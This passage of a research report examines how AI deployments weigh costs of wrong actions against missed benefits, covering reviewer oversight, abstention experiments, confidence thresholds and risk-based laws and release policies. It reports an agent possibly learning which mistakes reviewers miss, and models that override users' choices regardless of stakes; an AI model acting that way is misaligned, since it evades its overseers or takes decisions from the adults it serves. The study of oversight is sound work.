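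Some developers train their systems on users' reactions, which could make the problem worse. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary that an alert reviewer would question. If a developer treats that approval as a sign of good work, training will reward summaries that are easy to approve without checking. An agent could also learn which mistakes reviewers rarely notice.

The usual objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise, often several steps into a plan. The distinction is fair, but much of their evidence for lost skill is early, and some of it is people's own reports of feeling less engaged. The Swedish radiologists missed fewer cancers with AI support and raised no more false alarms, but their trial enrolled women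 for only 20 months, which may be too short for skills to fade.

Even an alert expert can't prevent harm if they can't stop the action in time. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that safety researchers worry, among other failures, about oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. Suppose an agent sends 50 payments a minute and a clerk notices something wrong after three minutes. By then 150 payments have gone out, and if the bank can't reverse them, the clerk is too late to prevent the loss. Holding each payment for one minute before it leaves wouldn't help this clerk much, but holding it for ten would let them cancel the whole batch.

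Several of these problems have partial remedies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, that agents present related actions together, and that staff take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. They would also exclude reviewers who benefit from an approval. These measures take time, so they raise k as well as q, and early evidence suggests that users dislike tools that force them to think harder.

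### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. An airport, for example, could put a fake weapon in a suitcase and see whether baggage screeners stop it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, would give human oversight no credit until someone has run such a test at a realistic workload.

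The test would measure how many planted errors the reviewers catch, how often they block acceptable actions, how far they defer to the machine and how quickly they raise the alarm. It would also check that they have the authority to act. If reviewers can't block or reverse an action, Srivastava would record the claim of human oversight as refuted, however many errors they catch. If the consequences are severe or irreversible, the team that runs the review couldn't rely on its own test results.

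Suppose the lender from the earlier examples mixes 60 bad loans into its officers' normal work, and the officers catch 45, or 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 85%. Srivastava would use the cautious end of the range, 62%. If the officers also refuse 5% of the good loans, and profits, losses and AI accuracy are the same as before, review is worth about $550 a loan before counting the officers' time.

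Now suppose the lender doubles the officers' workload and repeats the test. They catch only 10% of the bad loans and still refuse 5% of the good ones, so review is worth about $30 a loan. If their time costs more than that, the review loses money. The manager couldn't learn this from the approval records, which look the same whether officers are approving good loans or have stopped reading the applications.

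Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is hard when nobody knows what the next real error will look like. They can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 actions and the tester adds one in 100, reviewers will meet errors 11 times as often as usual and may become unusually alert. If so, a week-long test would overestimate how well they normally do, though the same effect could be a good reason to plant errors all the time, since reviewers would then have something to find. The tester must also make sure a planted error does no damage if somebody approves it.

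Srivastava acknowledges that the tests are costly and that people can game them, and nobody has yet shown that the method improves decisions. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting errors, worry that employers could use the results to judge their staff. They would prefer that a missed error led to a break, a change of task or more training. Reviewers who expect punishment for each miss might block everything that looks unusual, and the organisation would then lose many of the system's benefits.

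The proposal's main attraction is that it shifts part of the burden of proof onto human review. Companies often have to show that an AI system is accurate before they can use it, but they can usually add a human reviewer without showing that the reviewer catches errors. If the reviewers fail, the system must still meet the task's confidence threshold before it can act alone. The company may have to give reviewers fewer cases and more time, limit what the system can do, or keep it out of that task until either the reviewers or the system is good enough.

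## Do AI models become more cautious when errors cost more?

Human reviewers often see only the cases that an AI system passes to them. A hospital might let its system order routine tests but instruct it to refer serious cases to a doctor when it is unsure, which leaves the model to judge which cases qualify. The instruction works only if the model refers cases or stops more often as the harm from a wrong action grows relative to the benefit of a right one. Researchers have mostly tested for this behavior with exam questions, which a model can either answer or decline to answer (*abstain*).

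### A scoring rule that makes guessing costly

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and stating the scores in the question:

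right answer: 1 point

wrong answer: −t / (1 − t) points

"I don't know": 0 points

A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is above t. This matches the confidence threshold H / (B + H), which equals t when B = 1 and H = t / (1 − t).

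A right answer always earns one point under this rule, so raising t increases only the penalty for errors. The rule therefore tests whether a model responds to the ratio of harm to benefit, not to the overall stakes. Multiplying every score by a hundred leaves that ratio unchanged, so it shouldn't make a model abstain more.

### How models respond to higher penalties

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this kind of scoring for an experiment called RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked for an answer and a confidence level.

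With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were often wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, but it shouldn't have, because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be correct.

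All ten models date from 2025, and several are the smaller, cheaper versions of their families. A later version of the scoring proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. It offered a reward of t for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which leads to the same best choice. These larger models abstained more as t rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

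*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with similarly mixed results. In one from 2025, leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for errors grew, but their choices still didn't maximise their scores. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. In another experiment, the reward for abstaining affected the models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors did.

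Moon's own experiment separates how often a model abstains from whether it follows the threshold it is given. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The basic prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a threshold t. A second prompt added one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

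| Stated threshold | Abstention with the basic prompt | Abstention with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly reduced abstention with either prompt. A company that tested only the prompt with the extra line, at 75%, might conclude that its model was very cautious about serious errors, even though the model would have abstained just as often if errors mattered less.

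With the extra line, the models already abstained so often that the rate had little room to rise. That can't explain the result for the basic prompt, where they answered about three quarters of the questions at the lowest threshold. Some models also made decisions that no fixed level of confidence could justify, such as declining a question at a threshold of 50% but answering it at 90%. One model made such decisions on 40% of the questions.

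The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own accuracy, so Moon also supplied the probability. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated that the answer was, for example, 70% likely to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model that follows the rule should give this answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own accuracy, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

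### Confidence does affect abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence has a lot to do with whether it abstains, although the results above might suggest otherwise. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions in the second round, and its confidence in the first round was the best predictor of which ones. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold.

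To test whether confidence causes the decision, the researchers compared the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions where it was more and less confident. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions, to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the largest reduction they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised its confidence.

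In the last part of the study, the researchers stated a confidence threshold for answering in the prompt. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the threshold closely. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma barely responded to the wording that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 other versions and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

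The studies are compatible if models compare their confidence with a threshold that comes mostly from their training and the wording of the prompt. The stated consequences of an error would move that threshold part of the way in some models and hardly at all in others. Kumaran and colleagues' models responded more, perhaps because they were mostly larger than Moon's and were given a list of possible answers.

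A model with a fixed threshold will act too readily in some tasks and not readily enough in others. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would suit a task where a wrong action loses about 3.3 times as much as a right one gains. The lender in the earlier examples needs 87%, so a model that acted at 77% would approve some loans that lose money on average. The clot-dissolving drug was worth giving at any probability above 9%, so the same model would leave many patients untreated.

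### Leaving a choice to the user

A model can also respond to stakes by changing how far it defers to the user. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models weigh "autonomy", meaning the user's freedom to decide, against other values, including safety and helpfulness. In one scenario, a user with limited savings has had a bad day at work and wants help writing a letter of resignation, effective immediately. The model can favor autonomy by writing the letter, or it can first go through the user's savings, health insurance and job prospects.

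The researchers gave the same scenarios to 1,649 adults in the United States and to several versions of six model families. The table shows how often the adults and the newest version tested from each family chose autonomy.

| | Low-stakes scenarios | High-stakes scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 46% |
| Grok | 33% | 41% |
| Claude | 28% | 14% |
| DeepSeek | 3% | 5% |
| GPT | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% |
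| Llama | 0% | 0% |

People and Claude both deferred to the user somewhat less when more was at stake. Four of the other model families almost never deferred to the user, whatever the stakes. The oldest DeepSeek model had deferred to the user in 67% of low-stakes scenarios and in no high-stakes ones, so at least one family used to distinguish between the two and no longer does. A model that is equally protective everywhere may prevent some harm in dangerous situations, but it also interferes with adults' ordinary decisions.

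This is fairly weak evidence about stakes in general. Each of the models' figures comes from at most about 40 answers to only two scenarios, which the researchers reworded 20 times. Mitic and colleagues also call the resignation "low stakes" because nobody's safety is at risk, but leaving a job without savings could be one of the most serious decisions the user makes that year.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

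Developers can try to train a model to respond to a stated threshold by rewarding it according to the scoring rule. Earlier attempts failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to a step in how a common training method adjusts rewards. The method collects several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

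Suppose half the answers to a question are right and earn 1 point each. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation leaves them at 1 and −1. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the rewards of 1 and −9 also become 1 and −1. Because the division removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one, the model can't learn from that difference.

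He and colleagues dropped the division. The largest penalties could then have dominated training, so the researchers scaled down the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones at high thresholds. They used the same factor for both at any given threshold and proved that this leaves the best decision unchanged, which is another case of scale invariance.

A 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to be more careful when errors mattered more, but its accuracy was still below the 90% that the highest threshold required.

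Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained an open model that answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When the model was also asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered at least 93%.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A company can apply the threshold itself instead of relying on the model to do it. It can ask the model for an action and a confidence level, calculate H / (B + H) for the task, and have ordinary software block the action if the confidence is below that. Wang, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much this would have helped their ten models. The table gives results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by one plus the penalty to make them comparable, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

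| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning version) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Across the ten models, the outside threshold removed 40% to 99% of the loss, but every score was still below zero. GPT-5-nano did best, probably because it reported such low confidence that the software blocked nearly all its answers. On GPQA Diamond, where most of the models were right more often, the outside threshold improved all ten models' average scores across all penalties, and nine ended above zero.

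The software works well only if the confidence levels it receives are accurate. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of about 91% on two exams, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 26 percentage points on the first and 83 on the second.

A company can correct for this by recalibrating, using cases with known answers to convert the model's reports into realistic probabilities. Moon did this with the open models by asking them whether their own answers were correct. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the software let through 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers. At 50%, it scored clearly better than the prompt with the extra line, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%.

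Those results used calibration questions from the same sources as the test. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the software let through too many answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than never answering. Swapping the two sets made it too cautious. The software also needed enough calibration questions. For one model at the same threshold, 100 were too few to beat never answering, but 200 were enough.

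Serious cases are often rare, so a company may have very few to calibrate on. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refunds a year, only 20 of them for $4,000 or more, and its software lets a refund through only when the agent reports at least 95% confidence. The shop's records may show that the agent is right 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence, but nearly all of those records concern small refunds. If the agent is right only 90% of the time when it reports the same confidence on large refunds, the software will let through payments that it should have stopped. The 20 large refunds may not reveal the problem, because an agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of getting at least 19 of them (95%) right.

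If the threshold for large refunds were 99%, the shop would need 15 years to collect the 300 or so trials without an error. It could test the agent sooner on old or invented cases, provided they resembled real ones. It could also have a clerk decide large refunds while recording what the agent would have done, which would add real cases to the calibration data without letting the agent pay anyone.

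## Do laws that sort AI uses by risk weigh both kinds of error?

A shop can decide for itself which refunds its agent may pay. When an AI system scores borrowers, reads scans or drives a car, the law makes part of that decision. Five questions help to show how a law treats the two kinds of error:

- Does it count missed benefits?
- Does it compare the AI system with what would realistically happen without it?
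- As the risk rises, does it demand more ability, more evidence or more checking, or does it bar the system?
- Does it treat irreversible outcomes separately?
- Does it have an emergency route?

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition includes the expected loss from acting, (1 − p) × H, but not the expected gain, p × B. The Act bans a short list of practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. For some other systems, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, and it places few requirements on the rest.

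A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also perform a task on a list that includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that answers customers and pays refunds normally only has to disclose that it is an AI, while one that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

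The risk class therefore depends on the kind of task, not on how much is at stake. Scoring the credit of a person who wants to borrow $500 counts as high-risk, but scoring a company that wants $2 million does not, because the credit category covers only individuals.

The Act mainly requires evidence and checking for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, test the system, document how it works and keep logs. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure, so it doesn't fix a confidence threshold. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it runs, override its output and stop it. Nobody has to approve each action, so a high-risk system may still act under monitoring.

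Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they confirm only 1% of false matches but reject almost 10% of true ones. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

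Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, for example by planting some.

Under Article 6(3), a system used for a listed task is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, or prepare material for a person to assess. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. A provider that relies on it must still document its reasoning and register the system, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration form. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Commission's draft guidelines on classification as non-binding.

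The exemption makes sense if the human decision-maker is reliable, but it can reward a worse arrangement. Suppose a benefits office can use AI either to decide claims, with 95% accuracy, or only to sort documents for clerks, who decide with 90% accuracy. If a wrong decision costs a claimant $5,000, leaving decisions to clerks costs claimants an average of $250 more per case than letting the AI decide. The office pays none of the $250, and it avoids the high-risk duties.

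### Where benefits enter the AI Act

Some of the Act's bans have exceptions that allow for benefits. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not identify people in public by their faces in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. Before using such an exception, police must compare B and H by considering how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect people's rights. In an urgent case, they can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours.

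Two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The European Parliament and Council banned selling such a system only if it is either made for this purpose or foreseeably produces the material and lacks adequate safeguards, so a general image generator with adequate safeguards stays legal. The amendment's explanatory text also allows doctors to use AI on intimate images of a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

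The Commission must consider benefits when it revises the list of high-risk tasks. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reproduction of Article 7, the criteria include the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups and society. They also include how easily someone could reverse the outcome, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights can't count as easily reversible. But a hospital or lender can't use these criteria to argue that its own system is too beneficial to be high-risk.

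For medical devices, the EU's Medical Device Regulation fills much of this gap by requiring a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. The manufacturer of a system that reads stroke scans must therefore make the case for its benefits under that regulation. The AI Act adds duties about matters such as data and oversight, but does not itself account for the patients whom the system could save.

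The Act also has an emergency route, Article 46, which lets a national authority temporarily allow a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for reasons that include protecting life and health (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*). This could help an ambulance service that needs software to rank calls during an epidemic, but not a doctor with a single stroke patient who needs a decision within minutes.

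### A later start for high-risk duties

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The July amendment moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed tasks and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council cited the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and the cost of complying without them. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

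The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". For example, software that adjusts a lift's speed to save energy doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly provide more time.

A delay is a crude way to correct a rule that is too strict, because it relaxes the duties for every listed task at once, whether the missed benefits are large or small. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design. A company with a better version may therefore keep selling the old one to avoid the new duties. In the Norwegian comparison of screening software, the newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers, so continuing to sell the older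 one could mean missed diagnoses.

### Government decisions in Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely impact of the decision | How lasting it is | Who may make the final decision |
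|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Higher levels also require more outside review, fuller explanations and more senior approval. In the questionnaire, officials state what benefits they expect, whether they considered a process without automation, and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system. These are the right questions, but the answers don't relax the rules for a given level. At level III, a person must make the final decision however accurate the system is.

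In practice, Canadian officials sometimes treat the two errors differently. The immigration department lets software decide that some routine visitor-visa applicants are eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. A wrong refusal could keep someone from a family funeral, whereas after the software finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks for security and other problems before issuing the visa.

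The US government's main rules for its own agencies' use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. If the system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

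The impact assessment must include the expected benefit as well as the possible harms. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses software to spot patients at risk of suicide, and the required tests would take it out of service for six months. If the hospital can show that more patients would probably die without the software than because of its mistakes, the officer could let the hospital keep using it. The waiver therefore lets the officer consider the benefit that would be lost without the software, but the officer may get more blame for an error people can see than for one nobody notices.

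### How much a drug decision depends on a model

The FDA proposed another way of sorting AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, a draft guidance from January 2025. It applies when a company uses an AI model to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company rates two things:

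- *model influence*, which is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence
- *decision consequence*, which is how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong

Together they give the *model risk*, and a higher model risk calls for more thorough evidence that the model is credible.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which patients are at low risk, and those patients can go home after a dose without being monitored in hospital. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the choice, and the consequence of a mistake is high because the reaction could kill the patient. In another example, a model checks whether a factory has put the right amount of medicine in each vial. A mistake could be serious, but the factory also measures a sample of vials independently, so the model has less influence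 and its risk is only medium.

Model influence is useful because it accounts for other checks that can stop a model's error from causing harm. Suppose a model misses the fault in 1% of faulty batches, and the sample test would catch 90% of those. Then only one in 1,000 faulty batches would reach patients. A rule based on severity alone would treat the model the same with or without the sample test.

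The rating in the hospital example, though, reflects only the risk that a patient could die if the model wrongly sends them home. If the model wrongly keeps someone in, the patient loses a few days and the hospital loses a bed that someone else may need. The rating leaves out that loss, although the phrase "wrong decision" could cover it. The FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks later.

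The guidance also doesn't treat a high rating as a ban. A company whose model isn't credible enough can gather more data, add other evidence so that less depends on the model, add safeguards, or use the model for a narrower purpose.

### Careful and competent drivers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road ready to intervene, so safety doesn't depend on a supervisor who may get bored.

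The two aims can conflict. Suppose average drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, careful and competent drivers have 6, and an automated vehicle has 8. Replacing average drivers with the vehicle would prevent 20 serious crashes per billion miles, but strictly applying the higher standard would keep it off the road because careful and competent drivers are safer.

The higher standard is more reasonable if the vehicles would mostly replace sober, experienced taxi drivers. If those drivers have 60 serious crashes per billion miles, the same vehicle would cause 20 more over that distance. So q depends on who would otherwise be driving, and a regulator would need to know which trips the vehicles will replace. Waymo's figures compare its cars with all drivers, so they don't show whether the cars would meet the British standard.

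Parliament may also have wanted a margin for error, since the first estimates of a vehicle's safety will be uncertain. But that uncertainty is also a reason to allow limited trials, which produce evidence about how safe the vehicle is.

| Rules | Missed benefits | Realistic alternative | What rises with risk | Irreversible outcomes | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Considered when revising the high-risk list and in some exceptions to bans | Mainly in the police exception | Evidence and checking, with some bars | A factor in revising the list | Temporary authorisation |
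| Canada's directive | Recorded, but they don't relax the rules | Recorded, but it doesn't relax the rules | Evidence and checking, with a bar on final decisions by AI at levels III and IV | Built into the levels | None of its own |
| US agency rules | Part of the impact assessment | Can enter through a waiver | Evidence and checking | No separate class | A waiver may apply |
| FDA draft guidance | Left mainly to the decision about the drug | Looks at other evidence, not at who else could decide | Evidence | Part of the consequence rating | None of its own, but drugs have a separate route |
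| UK vehicle law | Counts crashes prevented | Compares vehicles with human drivers | One high standard of ability | No separate class | No special route |

### The case for counting only harm

A law that accounts only for the harms of AI use can still be sensible. Companies already have good reason to consider their own gains, so the law may need to cover only the harms to other people.

Suppose a company gains $100 when its AI system is right and loses $100 when it is wrong, and each mistake also costs bystanders $800. If the company doesn't have to cover the bystanders' losses, it will act whenever the system is more than 50% likely to be right. When everyone's losses are counted, the harm from a mistake (H) is $900 and the benefit of being right (B) is $100, so the threshold should be 90%. If the law makes the company pay the bystanders, the company will adopt the 90% threshold on its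 own, and no official has to estimate the benefit.

The argument fails when other people share the benefit. Suppose the system belongs to a hospital, and a right action is worth another $8,900 to the patient. B is now $9,000 and H is still $900, so the threshold should be about 9%. But a hospital that pays for every harm and gains only $100 from a right action will still wait until the system is 90% likely to be right. Making the hospital pay for every harm is supposed to protect patients, but they would lose a great deal from it in this case.

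Real hospitals are less selfish than that, because they have duties to their patients and receive some of the benefit through fees and reputation. The defence is also stronger when customers pay roughly what a service is worth to them, because the company's revenue then reflects their benefit. It is weakest for public services, emergencies and infectious diseases, where many of the people who benefit don't pay the deployer.

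Even where the argument works, it supports liability better than a fixed limit on harm. A company that must pay for harm can still decide that a large benefit makes the risk worthwhile. If the law forbids any system above a certain level of risk, the company can't act on what it knows about the benefits.

Another defence is that governments shouldn't trade people's rights for other people's convenience. This is persuasive for some of the AI Act's bans. A government should be able to ban fake intimate images of a person without anyone having to show that they do more harm than good. The argument also supports something like Ross's floor when an AI system accuses someone of fraud.

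But most high-risk systems don't violate anyone's rights just by operating, and holding one back can also leave people without something they have a right to, as when a refugee waits two extra years for protection because an office can't process claims. The exception for police face recognition shows that European legislators accept some weighing even when fundamental rights are at stake. Where people have a strong interest in a human hearing their case, the law could often protect that interest with a right of appeal to a person, without requiring a person to make every first decision.

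Simple classes are also cheaper to apply. Suppose a full comparison of benefits and harms costs $50,000 for each AI system and always gives the right answer, while sorting the system into a class costs $5,000 but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If each wrong answer loses $200,000, sorting costs an average of $15,000 per system, including mistakes, so it is the better choice. If each wrong answer loses $2 million, that average rises to $105,000, and the full comparison is better.

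So this defence is strongest for ordinary uses and weakens as the stakes rise, though many people would apply it the other way round. A law can use simple classes for most systems and allow a full comparison when the stakes are high, much as the US waiver does.

Companies that want permission will also probably exaggerate the benefits of their systems in a full comparison, and officials may find these claims hard to check. This is a good reason to make companies prove the benefits, but not to assume there are none.

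Risk classes can also be too broad. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers for agents, based on the likely consequences of failure. It puts healthcare in the top tier, for irreversible harm, and scheduling two tiers lower. An agent that books hospital appointments would fit both. The healthcare rules would make the hospital pay for safeguards that suit a surgical robot, but the scheduling rules could let through a mistake that delays an urgent scan.

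### Duties to test and outright bars

Much regulation that appears to consider only harm requires better evidence or more checking. The earlier results support such requirements more readily than a ban, because testing can reduce both kinds of error and is usually more valuable when the stakes are higher.

Suppose the high-risk duties cost a provider $400,000 for each system. If a good system makes each decision worth $20 more than it is under the present arrangement, it must make 20,000 decisions to cover that cost. If the gain is $2,000 per decision, it needs only 200. Higher stakes therefore make the duties easier to justify, provided they don't cause much delay. But a ban on the system becomes more expensive as the stakes rise, because it gives up $2,000 on each decision instead of $20.

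Raposo's complaint that the duties are excessive is therefore most convincing for the smaller uses in the high-risk class, such as software that scores a few hundred people a year for $500 loans. A system for a rare disease has a similar problem, because even a large benefit for each of a very few patients may not cover a fixed cost. The July amendment lets small and medium-sized companies use simpler paperwork, but large companies can also make systems that serve few people.

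A demand for evidence can also act as a ban if nobody can meet it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. That may be the right result for an agent that could do serious damage, since an old test is weak evidence about a system that has since changed. The provider could still freeze the agent's behaviour between tests, or limit what it can do. But missing standards can hold up even a reliable system, because its provider doesn't know what proof a regulator will accept.

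Canada's rule for levels III and IV bars software from acting alone, no matter how strong the evidence for it. Suppose a disability benefit falls in level III, and in tests software wrongly refuses 2% of entitled applicants while officers wrongly refuse 6%. For every 10,000 entitled applicants, leaving the decision to officers would deny payments to 400 more people than leaving it to the software. Officers could avoid most of those mistakes by following the software's advice, but their approval would add less the more closely they followed it.

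## Do developers' release rules and agent permissions weigh both kinds of error?

The software in a benefits office often runs on a model that a private company has already chosen to release, a decision that affects every user at once. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable of its time, can help millions of people write code or understand a diagnosis, but it can also help a few of them attack a hospital's computers. Its developer has to decide who may use it and with what safeguards. Anyone who builds an agent on the model then has to decide which actions the agent may take on its own.

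### What triggers stricter safeguards

Developers have written their own rules for releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (current version effective July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Both companies add safeguards when a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

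OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with *High* capability, and also during development for models with *Critical* capability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The skills that trigger these rules are also useful. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that cyber capabilities can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. A more capable model therefore raises both B and H, and a capability test can't show which has grown faster. But developers usually respond to a crossed threshold with safeguards rather than a ban, and a good safeguard removes more harm than benefit. If a filter blocks 95% of attackers' requests and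 1% of defenders', it removes most of H while preserving most of B.

OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's capability, the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models, but the framework doesn't include the model's benefits among the factors to consider. This is a ceiling on expected harm, like the ones in aviation, although OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and could take benefits into account. Anthropic comes closer to a full comparison of risks and benefits, because it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks in a report it publishes every three to six months. Its policy doesn't include a method for deciding this.

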